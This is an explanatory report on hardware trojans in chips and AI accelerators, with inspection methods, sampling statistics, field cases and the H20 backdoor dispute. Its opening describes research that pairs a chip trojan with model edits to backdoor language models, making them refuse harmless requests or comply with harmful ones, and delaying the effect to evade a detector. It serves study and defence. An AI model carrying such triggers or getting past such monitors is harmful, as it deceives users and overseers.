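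In November 2026, *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* extended the method to language models. Raising one score is not enough to control a whole reply, so the attacker edits the model twice. One edit makes the trigger put certain internal values in an unusual order, which the chip can detect with at most eight comparisons. The other makes the model give the attacker's reply when it receives a rare internal signal. Only the trojan supplies that signal, so the edited model behaves normally on a clean chip.

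The researchers used three main models with 1.5 billion to 6.7 billion parameters. With triggers in the user's prompt, they report a best success rate of 99.5 per cent for making a model refuse harmless requests, although one of their detailed results reaches 99.9 per cent. They made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests less often, about 82 per cent of the time. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, success ranged from 78 to 96 per cent depending on the task.

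The trigger can also come from the model's reply. If a user asks for a good AI assistant and the model starts to name OpenAI, the chip can react to the name and make the model refuse. The chip can do this because it processes the prompt and the reply in separate phases. The attack's success rate was at least 99.7 per cent on the two models tested, and a filter that checks only prompts would not stop it.

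Testing the model and chip together sometimes exposed the attack. One detector caught between 93 and 97 per cent of harmful replies by examining their first ten tokens (word fragments) if the attack took effect immediately. When the attack was delayed by 32 tokens, the detector caught at most 12 per cent, even when it examined more of each reply.

The trojan added four lookup tables and six one-bit memory cells to a programmable-chip design that already had about 233,000 lookup tables and 142,000 memory cells. But this design runs a model with only 260,000 parameters, while Llama 2 has 6.7 billion, about 26,000 times as many. The success rates for the larger models therefore presumably come from simulating the trojan's effect in software.

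The attack's 99.5 per cent success rate assumes a supplier who has the customer's weights and also builds a custom edge accelerator for that model. A seller of standard accelerators does not normally control both the model and the chip. The researchers did not test a data-centre GPU, and their evaluation did not include physical inspection or electrical measurements.

### Making arithmetic circuits wear out

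An attacker can sabotage a chip without knowing anything about the model it runs. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes an attack that exploits the fact that A + B equals B + A. Swapping an adder circuit's input wires doesn't change its answer, but it does change which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress. This stress ages transistors and slows them down. If the attacker concentrates it on a few of them, the adder eventually produces its answer too late for the next step, and the chip calculates with a wrong number. The attack adds no circuitry, and a new chip passes its tests because its answers are still correct.

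The researchers simulated this on a 22-nanometre process. After four years, the delay was 29 per cent greater than with normal ageing in one kind of 8-bit multiplier and 48 per cent greater in another. The accuracy of AI models fell by up to 64 per cent. The average loss was 51 per cent for image models but only 14 per cent for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The transformer in the test was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which classified sentences as positive or negative.

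Accuracy hardly changed in the first years, because chipmakers leave a safety margin for ageing. A data centre would avoid most of the damage only if it replaced its accelerators before that margin ran out. A saboteur could not choose when the errors began, so the attack would be of little use in a crisis, but it would suit a state that wanted a rival's chips to seem unreliable.

### Comparing chips with their design files

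An inspector can photograph a finished chip and compare it with the design to find changes the foundry made. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips from successive generations. Each generation is named after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer chips with finer features.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one group altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips, because the team could not add trojans to existing chips. The group made ten changes to each file. Compared with its altered file, a chip had an extra logic cell (a small ready-made block that performs one logical operation) in some places and a different cell in others. A second group, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the back of each chip,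 photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to look for differences from the files.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

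The software found every added cell. It missed three substitutions, all on the newest chip, where a cell had been replaced with one that looked similar. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

The group that made the changes chose their positions at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* tested how much this matters in 2026, using the same photographs. Its improved method compares the positions of the tiny metal contacts in each cell and finds all 40 of the original changes. But on the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cell types had identical contact patterns and different functions, often exactly opposite ones, so better photographs of the same layer would not distinguish them. The 90-nanometre and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair.

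The researchers then used lookalike cells to design a trojan for a small open-source processor, but did not manufacture it. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. This trojan has no trigger, so any program that succeeded in doing something forbidden would reveal it. A version that stayed dormant would need many more swaps, each giving an inspector another chance to notice.

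Designers can prevent this attack by not using the lookalike cells. Leaving out nine cell types increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by only 0.022 per cent. The researchers predict that newer generations will have more lookalikes, but they had only one 28-nanometre cell library to study, and today's leading accelerators are several generations newer.

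Chip size is a more immediate obstacle. The photographs of the 28-nanometre chip covered less than one square millimetre and took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years for a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that factories print in one piece. Purpose-built microscopes are faster, but current accelerators have much smaller features. A chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms at the 28-nanometre chip's rate, and people would have to check those that software could not dismiss.

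### X-rays and electrical measurements

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so it can only show that a sample was clean. X-rays could in principle let a buyer inspect a chip and then use it. An ordinary X-ray machine can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, as it did in the typewriters from the Moscow embassy, but it cannot resolve individual transistors.

Sharper X-ray images require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. In 2017 Holler and colleagues used one in Switzerland to make three-dimensional images of chip wiring with a resolution of about 15 nanometres. They had to cut out samples roughly ten micrometres across, which damaged the chip. A chip of 800 square millimetres contains about eight million areas of that size. Later work has improved the resolution to about four nanometres, but the sharpest images still cover only a tiny part of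 a chip. X-rays also show metal wiring far better than doping, so they would be poor at finding Becker's trojan.

Electrical fingerprinting leaves the chip intact and is much cheaper. The inspector measures the chip's power use, its electromagnetic emissions or the time signals take to travel through it, and compares the results with those from clean chips. A trojan uses some power and may slow the signals it touches. The comparison is difficult because no two chips are identical, even when they come from the same factory.

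The language-model trojan, for example, raised the estimated power of its small test design by 0.07 per cent, from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. If power use normally varied between chips with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, an inspector comparing average power would need about 41,000 altered chips and 41,000 clean ones for that difference to reach two standard errors. In an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts, the same seven milliwatts would be 0.0007 per cent of the total.

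An inspector can improve the chance of detecting a trojan by measuring one small region at a time, or by running a program that keeps most of the chip idle. Some designs include sensors for this purpose. But a trojan that is waiting for its trigger may do very little, and the inspector does not know which region to measure. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* still recommends electrical tests as a routine check because they cost much less than microscopy.

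### What AI adds to the search

Puschner's team missed three changes in 2023, and Ruhr University Bochum thought machine learning could probably find them. The 2026 method found them by comparing contact positions, without training a neural network. Other researchers use neural networks to pick out cells and contacts in microscope images. This should help with the many images of a large chip, but it cannot help tell apart two cells that look the same.

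AI can also examine a chip design before manufacture. In 2025 a team at the University of Missouri used language models to read chip design code and reported accuracy of up to 97 per cent in identifying trojans from a public collection. Such collections contain a far higher share of trojans than real designs do. If a tool is wrong about 3 per cent of clean blocks, and an engineer runs it on 10,000 blocks of which one contains a trojan, it will probably flag that block along with about 300 clean ones. A chip company could manage to check that many, so the tool would still be useful.

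New kinds of trojan are a bigger problem, because detectors learn from examples of known ones. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* argues that GNN4TJ, a neural network that looks for suspicious structures in design code, would miss the paper's trojan, which lacks the counters and fixed comparisons common in the training examples. Another approach looks for signals that almost never change, since a trigger has to be rare. But each comparison in this trojan comes out true for about half of all inputs, and only the combination is rare. The researchers also fed the design between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs, none of which activated the trojan.

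Random testing is very unlikely to find a long trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester checking a billion values a second would need about 585 years to check them all.

### How many chips to test

A buyer who has to destroy chips to inspect them can examine only a sample. Suppose that a share p of all the chips are altered, that the buyer picks n of them at random, and that the inspection never misses. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is

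1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 300 chips this way gives a 95 per cent chance of discovering tampering that affects 1 per cent of chips. If tampering affects only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The same formula shows what a buyer can conclude from finding nothing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

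p = 3/n

If a buyer tests 300 chips and finds them all clean, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the supply has been altered. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, that would still leave room for about 1,000 altered ones. One altered chip could be enough to steal an encryption key, but a shutdown of 1,000 chips would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. Sampling therefore protects much better against mass sabotage than against spying.

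Real inspections miss some altered chips. If a test detects an altered chip with probability s, then p in the formula becomes sp. Puschner and colleagues found seven of the ten changes on their 28-nanometre chip. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, 300 tests would have an 88 per cent chance of discovering tampering at the 1 per cent level, and the buyer would need 427 tests to raise that chance back to 95 per cent. If the test detected only one altered chip in ten, 300 tests would be no more likely to discover tampering at the 1 per cent level than 300 perfect tests would at the 0.1 per cent level.

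The formula also assumes that altered chips are scattered evenly through the supply. If a foundry instead alters every chip in one out of every hundred production batches, a buyer who tests 300 chips from only three batches has about a 3 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Testing one chip from each of 300 batches raises that chance back to 95 per cent. A buyer who knows that whole batches are altered can check each batch by testing a single chip.

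A state that intercepts parcels can alter only the servers on their way to one military laboratory. Tests on other customers' chips will then find nothing, however many are tested, so the laboratory has to draw the sample from its own deliveries. It also has to choose the chips itself, because a seller who knows which ones will go under the microscope can make sure that those are clean.

### When every copy has the trapdoor

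All these comparisons need a clean reference. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and look only for changes made during manufacturing or transport. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* makes the same assumption.

If the designer put the trapdoor in, the assumption is false. The layout file contains the trapdoor, and so does every chip that a foundry correctly makes from it. A microscope image will match the file, but this only confirms that the foundry followed the design. The electrical fingerprints of any two chips will differ only by the usual manufacturing variation. Testing more chips makes no difference, because p is 100 per cent but s is zero.

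Comparison therefore protects some parties better than others. Nvidia can check chips from TSMC against its own design files, and Washington could do the same if Nvidia shared them. A Chinese buyer has neither the files nor a chip it knows is clean. It can compare Nvidia's chips with one another, which might reveal that someone had altered one shipment, but it cannot detect something that Nvidia put in all of them. Foreign buyers of Huawei's accelerators are in the same position.

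A buyer could partly get round this by comparing an export version, such as the H20, with the version sold in the United States. But export limits also make the two differ, so a buyer who found a difference would still have to work out what it was for. If both versions contained the trapdoor, the comparison would not reveal it.

Without a reference, an inspector has to work out what the circuits do and judge whether each function belongs there. This is practical for a small open-source processor, but for an accelerator with billions of transistors and no public design, it would be a huge reverse-engineering project, and the answer might still be ambiguous. Inspectors have found unexplained functions in real devices this way, but such a function may be a testing aid that an engineer forgot to document.

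The designer could help by opening its files to the buyer's experts, perhaps under a treaty on shared inspection. The experts could search the design for suspicious logic and use microscopy to check that the chips match it. They would need both steps because a clean design does not rule out tampering at the foundry. However, the inspection would expose the designer's most valuable trade secrets to experts from a country whose chipmakers are trying to overtake it.

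## Suspect hardware examined in the field

Laboratory researchers know what they have hidden in a chip. Someone who finds an odd function in a product on the market has to work out why it is there, and news reports often run several separate claims together. Four questions help to keep them apart:

- Does the function exist?
- Did someone intend it as hidden access?
- Did a state direct them?
- Has anyone used it against an owner?

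### Factory test functions

The ProASIC3 is an American chip used in weapons, aircraft and nuclear power plants. It is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The configuration can be a valuable secret. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) showed that it could be read back out of the chip, which the chip's designer, Actel, had promised was impossible.

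The researchers worked through the port that factories use to test new chips. They learned the commands for normal operations from Actel's design software, then tried other commands while measuring the chip's power use. One undocumented function needed a 128-bit key. The power measurements revealed so little about the key that the researchers estimated standard equipment would take about 2,000 years to extract it. Their own, more sensitive method took about a day. With the key, they could read the configuration and rewrite protected memory. They also recovered a configuration from an erased chip, which would be a serious problem for a weapon that is supposed to wipe itself on capture.

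Microsemi, which had bought Actel, said the key was for an internal facility used in factory tests and failure analysis. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the company said it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it without the customer's own passcode. It also said it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not contacted it, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*. The researchers replied that the same key worked on four of the company's product families. They added that the passcode protected the function only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Microsemi did not tell customers about.

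Errata Security (2012), a security company's blog, accused both sides of dishonesty. It pointed out that Microsemi had ignored the researchers' main finding, that they had read a configuration the company had called unreadable.

Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. Engineers had therefore put it there on purpose. Skorobogatov and Woods call it a backdoor because it opens customers' protected designs, which ordinary test commands should not do. They also found traces of it in Actel's software, where it is part of the chip's security system, but that evidence is consistent with Microsemi's explanation too. Whatever the engineers intended, anyone with a key to every customer's chip has the same power a trapdoor would give them.

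Some news reports blamed China for the function. Skorobogatov writes that he and Woods never did, although a letter he had sent to governments described the chip as made in China. The letter also asked for more funding, so the researchers had a financial reason to stress the danger. The traces in Actel's software suggest that the function came from the American designer. A researcher quoted by Schneier also thought it highly improbable that a factory could have added something so complex, though a factory might have switched a disabled function back on. Nobody has published evidence that a government ordered the function or that an attacker has used it.

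A 2025 dispute about a Chinese chip mostly ended within a week. In early March, the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip that the Shanghai company Espressif sells for household and industrial devices. The chip accepts 29 undocumented commands, some of which read and write its memory, according to *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. On 9 March, Tarlogic (2025) said that "hidden feature" was a more appropriate term than "backdoor".

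The next day Espressif (2025) explained that the commands were for debugging and could not be triggered over Bluetooth or the internet, and promised a software fix to remove them. An attacker would first need control of the device's own software, or of a second processor wired to the chip. Tarlogic still thought the commands could help someone tamper with devices in the supply chain. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, classifies the commands as "Hidden Functionality", a category that does not imply any motive.

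### One key for every card

Many hotels and offices use access cards based on MIFARE Classic, a design from the Dutch company NXP. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes compatible chips without a licence. In 2020 it released one, the FM11RF08S, that resisted every known attack that used only the card. *MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) describes how the French security company Quarkslab got past the chip's protections. Teuwen sent the card commands slightly outside the documented range, and some worked, but only with an unknown key. He recovered the key and found that it was the same on every card of this type.

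Anyone who knows that key can copy a card after a few minutes' access to it, even if the hotel has set its own keys. Recovering all 32 keys on one test card took about 17 minutes, and the slowest arrangement Teuwen tried took about 33. A dishonest supplier could do it almost instantly by recording some data from each card before delivery. Quarkslab (2024) found Fudan's cards in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and thought many customers did not know whose chips they had bought.

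The function's history makes it harder to blame Beijing. Fudan's previous chip, on sale since at least 2007, has a similar function with a different universal key. That older key also works on NXP cards from 1998 to 2001 and on cards from the German company Infineon, some of which may date from 1996. Fudan may have copied the function along with the rest of a European design. But the 2020 chip has a new key, so someone at Fudan almost certainly knew about the function and chose to keep it.

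Fudan does not appear to have explained the function publicly, so its purpose is unknown. Another undocumented feature of the same chip has a harmless use, letting Fudan's phone app check that a card is genuine. Nobody has published evidence that a state ordered the universal key or that a thief or spy has used it. The key would add little for an attacker with access to the hotel's card readers, because flaws in the MIFARE Classic protocol already reveal the keys there. It is much more useful to someone who has only the card, since Fudan had blocked the other known attacks on the card.

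The researchers found the functions in the ProASIC3 and Fudan chips by sending undocumented commands and seeing how the chips responded, so neither search needed a clean reference. A buyer without the design files could try the same method on an AI accelerator, but the method would miss a timer or a trojan with a long trigger.

### A feature that attackers already knew

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its employees' iPhones and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The attack started with an iMessage that the victim did not have to open, then used a series of software flaws to take control of the phone's memory. Recent iPhones have an extra hardware protection for the most sensitive part of that memory. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) of Kaspersky explained that the attackers bypassed this protection with an undocumented feature of Apple's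 chips.

To use the feature, a program puts data, a destination address and a short check code into certain hardware registers, small storage cells that control a circuit. The feature then writes the data directly to that address. Larin found no mention of these registers in Apple's firmware or published source code. He traced them to the part of the chip that handles graphics. The M1 chip used in Macs also had the feature, but the Mac's operating system never used the registers while he monitored them.

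Kaspersky's researchers first guessed that Apple had included the feature for debugging or factory tests, or by mistake. In January 2024 the hardware expert Hector Martin recognised the check code as an error-correcting code, a standard way to repair flipped bits in memory. This suggested that the feature gives direct access to the processor's cache, its small, fast working memory. Engineers could use that access to test the cache, which makes the debugging explanation more likely.

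How the attackers learned about the feature is still unknown. They could have worked out the code by trial and error, but they would also have needed to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues leave open whether the attackers discovered all this themselves or someone revealed it by mistake. A third possibility is that an insider told them.

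Russia's security service accused the NSA of the attack and Apple of helping. Apple said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in its products. The Russian officials offered no evidence, and Kaspersky could not attribute the attack to any known group, according to BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature*. An operation this elaborate probably had a state behind it, but a state's use of the feature would not show that it had asked Apple to build it.

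Instead of installing a trapdoor, a state could also more cheaply steal a chipmaker's internal documents, or recruit someone who has read them, and look for a test function already in every chip. Even if someone discovered the operation, the function would still look like something an engineer had left behind. AI accelerators need test functions too, and a company's internal manuals may describe many that customers never hear about.

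After Kaspersky (2023) told Apple about the feature, Apple blocked access to it with a software update, which was possible because the operating system controls which registers a program can reach. Skorobogatov and Woods, by contrast, saw no way to remove the ProASIC3 function without replacing the chip. An owner's ability to block a hidden function in an accelerator would similarly depend on whether software the owner trusts controls the attacker's access to it.

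### Radios in solar inverters and cranes

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters when they took apart equipment connected to the grid to check its security. Inverters convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. One of the sources said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

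Utilities use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A cellular radio has its own connection, so it could bypass them. But the sources did not name the manufacturers, and nobody has published photographs or part numbers that would let others check the finding. The US Department of Energy said manufacturers often fail to document functions properly, and that an undocumented function might not be malicious. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to smear Chinese achievements.

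Many inverters have an ordinary internet connection for updates and maintenance, so a supplier may not need a hidden radio to turn one off. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and China's Deye. The case is good evidence that suppliers can shut down equipment they have already sold, but the cause appears to have been commercial.

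More of the evidence about modems on Chinese port cranes is public. ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built about 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports. In 2024 two US House committees reported that some of these cranes had cellular modems that the ports had not ordered and that the cranes could work without. The committees warned that the modems could bypass firewalls and collect data.

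ZPMC said that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk, and the American Association of Port Authorities knew of no security breach involving one. Manufacturers commonly use modems to monitor machines and plan repairs, which would explain the modems without any spying. The committees also reported that ZPMC had repeatedly asked ports for remote access to their cranes. Beijing could pressure ZPMC because it is state-owned, but the committees published no evidence that Beijing had ordered the modems' installation.

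### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

The main doubt about the devices in the inverters and cranes is their purpose, but the devices reported in Supermicro's servers may not have existed. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese military unit had arranged for subcontractors' factories to add chips about the size of a grain of rice to the company's circuit boards. It said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources but did not produce an altered board.

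Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested current boards and older boards of the type described in the article. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that the investigators had found no malicious hardware in a representative sample, but it did not say how many boards they had tested.

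In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account that named some of its sources, including former American officials. It said the Pentagon had found malicious start-up code in its Supermicro servers in 2010, and Intel had traced a 2014 break-in to an update from Supermicro's website. It also said the FBI had warned some companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article a mixture of old and inaccurate allegations, and the NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident. Even if the claims about start-up code and updates are true, they do not show that anyone added a chip.

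An extra component on a circuit board is much easier to prove than a few altered transistors. Suppose that the implants reached 30 companies, and that each company had a 5 per cent chance of an altered board becoming public by now. The chance that no board had become public from any of them would be about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰). Since none has, someone who first gave the story a 50 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 18 per cent. The drop would be smaller if the US government had asked all the companies to stay silent, because their chances of disclosure would then not be independent.

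### Trackers in AI server shipments

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reuters reported this in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The authorities wanted to build cases against people who break export controls, and they tracked only shipments under investigation.

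The trackers were usually in the packaging. One source described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. In a separate smuggling case, American prosecutors quoted a message in which one suspect told another to look carefully for a tracker. Dell said it was not aware of a government programme to put trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia declined to comment.

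American investigators have used this method for decades. Reuters cites a court decision describing how customs officers intercepted a crate shipped by Hughes Aircraft in 1985 and put a tracking device in it. Of the devices in this section, only the recent trackers are reported to have been deliberately hidden by a state and used. They are also the only ones found with AI accelerators.

But a tracker is a separate device that uses its own radio to report where the shipment is. It does not alter the accelerator, and it cannot read a model's weights, change a calculation or stop the chip. Anyone who finds it can remove it, which is impossible with a hardware trojan. A tracker also affects only the shipment that contains it, while a change to the chip's design would affect every customer.

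A tracker inside a server is still an added component, and someone has to open the server to install it. Reuters could not establish who had installed the trackers or when during shipping. Anyone who can install a tracker could instead install an implant that attacks the machine, as the NSA did with intercepted network equipment. The trackers therefore show that the United States can get access to some AI servers before they are delivered, but not that it has altered the chips in them.

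### The answers compared

| Case | Who examined it | Does the function exist? | Was it meant as hidden access? | Did a state direct it? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 | Cambridge and Quo Vadis Labs | Yes | Disputed; Microsemi says factory testing | No evidence | No known case |
| ESP32 | Tarlogic | Yes | Probably not; debugging | No evidence | No known case |
| Fudan cards | Quarkslab | Yes | Unknown | No evidence | No known case |
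| Apple chips | Kaspersky | Yes | Probably not; testing | No evidence for the feature itself | Yes, to install spyware |
| Solar inverters | Unnamed American experts | Yes, according to anonymous sources | Unknown | No public evidence | No known case for the hidden devices |
| Port cranes | Ports and congressional investigators | Yes, according to House committees | Unknown | No public evidence | No known breach |
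| Supermicro servers | Unnamed investigators; Supermicro's own auditors | Unproven | Yes, if the reports are true | Alleged | Alleged |
| Server trackers | Resellers who found them | Yes, according to anonymous sources | Hidden, but for location only | Yes, the United States | Yes, in smuggling investigations |

The four chip functions have the best technical evidence, because the researchers published enough for others to repeat their work, but the least evidence of state direction. The Supermicro reports contain the most serious accusation against a state, but no outsider can examine the hardware they describe. No case includes proof that a state had a hidden function built into a chip for spying or sabotage.

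### The search for trojans in AI accelerators

Surveys of hardware trojans have reached much the same conclusion. Becker's team, which designed the doping trojan, wrote in the abstract of a 2014 version of its paper that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice (reprinted in Schneier 2018, *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*). Ten years later, Sahu still found a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" of backdoors in chips.

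Sahu suggests four explanations for the lack of confirmed cases. Good backdoors are extremely hard to detect, the attacker's risk is high relative to the possible gain, a backdoor can pass for an accident, and people in the hardware industry are reluctant to disclose flaws. Only the high risk to the attacker implies that trojans are rare. The other three would keep the number of confirmed cases low even if trojans were common, so the lack of cases does not show which explanation matters most.

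There is even less public evidence about AI accelerators. No public report describes a laboratory searching one for hardware trojans. China made allegations about Nvidia's H20 in 2025 without publishing an examination of the chip. Companies do take accelerators apart for other reasons. TechInsights, for example, opened Huawei's Ascend chips to find out who had made the silicon and memory, which requires far less detail than checking every circuit.

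Researchers also look for accidental flaws. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto showed that a program could flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card and ruin the accuracy of an AI model stored there. They ran software on the card but did not check whether its circuits matched the design. Nvidia and its largest customers may have examined its cards more thoroughly in private, but unpublished clean results cannot reassure other buyers.

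### The missing denominator

Estimating how common trapdoors are requires dividing the number found by the number of products examined. The field cases give only part of the number found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the American experts had taken apart. Without that total, a finding of five undocumented radios could mean that the problem is widespread, if the experts examined ten inverters, or rare, if they examined 5,000.

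The cranes come closest to having a known number of inspected units from which to calculate a rate of suspicious finds. The US Coast Guard said in February 2024 that its cyber teams had assessed or searched 92 of the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes in American ports, but it did not say how it had chosen them. The House committees did not report how many of those 92 had unexplained modems, so dividing the committees' finds by 92 could mix two different groups of cranes.

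How inspectors choose products matters as much as how many they examine. Skorobogatov and Woods picked the ProASIC3 because of its strong security claims and its use in military and industrial systems, and Teuwen picked a card that had resisted earlier attacks. Kaspersky found the Apple feature because someone had attacked its staff. Products singled out in these ways are more likely to contain something interesting, so they are weak evidence about the average chip. If 1 per cent of all products had a hidden function, and 10 per cent of suspicious-looking ones did, inspectors who examined only the suspicious ones would overestimate the rate tenfold.

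Researchers also have little reason to publish when they find nothing. Suppose 20 laboratories each examine 50 randomly chosen products, and 1 per cent of products have a hidden function. If the tests never miss, the laboratories will find about ten such functions and get about 990 clean results. If they publish only the ten finds, readers will see the same reports as if the laboratories had examined only ten products and found a hidden function in every one.

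Even a full count of hidden functions would depend on whether people counted cards or designs. Fudan's universal key is in every FM11RF08S, so counting cards would make hidden functions look extremely common, while counting designs would add only one. The number of designs better shows how often companies build in such functions, and the number of cards better shows how many customers are exposed. Neither measures how common state sabotage is, because the function may have had nothing to do with a state.

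No one has published a count of clean examinations of AI accelerators, so the 3/n bound on the share of altered chips cannot be calculated for them. To produce a useful count, inspectors would have to choose chips at random and publish every result, including the clean ones. They would also have to measure how often their method finds trojans that someone else has hidden, as Puschner's team did with its four chips.

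## The H20 dispute and government restrictions on foreign chips

Governments may have searched AI accelerators for trojans without publishing the results, and their spies may have learned of some. A government that gives up useful foreign chips could therefore be acting on secret knowledge of a trapdoor. China's treatment of Nvidia's H20 is the best test of this idea for AI accelerators, because Chinese officials first warned of backdoors in the chip and then discouraged companies from buying it.

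### From reopened sales to a summons

In April 2025 the US government began to require an export licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2026, quarterly filing). The Trump administration reversed course in July, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced the return of sales during a visit to Beijing (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from chip sales to China, according to *Nvidia has a China problem* (Axios, 2025).

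Meanwhile, American politicians were discussing how to track exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in late July the White House published an AI plan in which it told agencies to explore location verification. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, and suggested using domestic chips for the most confidential posts.

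On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement in full. The regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature".

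This wording does not quite accuse Nvidia of having built either function into the H20, because a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. Some English-language reports made a stronger claim. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes one, according to which the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking".

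A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, the maximum company fine for the violations at issue is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023 and lost much of its Chinese business.

### What each side published

The regulator published no test results and did not name the American experts. The German technology site heise online, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), said it knew of no confirmation that the technologies existed. A likely source of the regulator's claims is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published that May. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent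 experts agreed. But Reuters reported that a mechanism to stop unlicensed chips from starting up would be harder to build. If the regulator relied on this article, the article supported the claim about tracking much better than the one about shutdown.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and expanded on the denial in a blog post on 5 August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* identifies the author as David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer. Reber writes that the company's GPUs have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that a backdoor would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the failure of the Clipper chip and companies' rush to fix Spectre and Meltdown as evidence that the industry removes weaknesses and should not add them.

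Those are good reasons for Nvidia not to want a trapdoor, but they don't show whether the H20 has one. Neither side proposed a test that would have settled the matter. Reber praises "independent validation" but offers no outside audit, test data or access to design files. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", according to a Reuters story reposted in SemiWiki's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

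The most detailed Chinese case came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuantiantan's *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), a machine translation of the article, describes several ways to disable an H20. A circuit in the power management unit could cut power after a set time, the start-up firmware could require authorisation to run, or an update to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, could deliver a command. These methods are technically plausible, but the article cites no examination of an H20. It gives the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours, about three weeks. Chinese data centres had been using H20s since 2024, so a timer that short would already have gone off.

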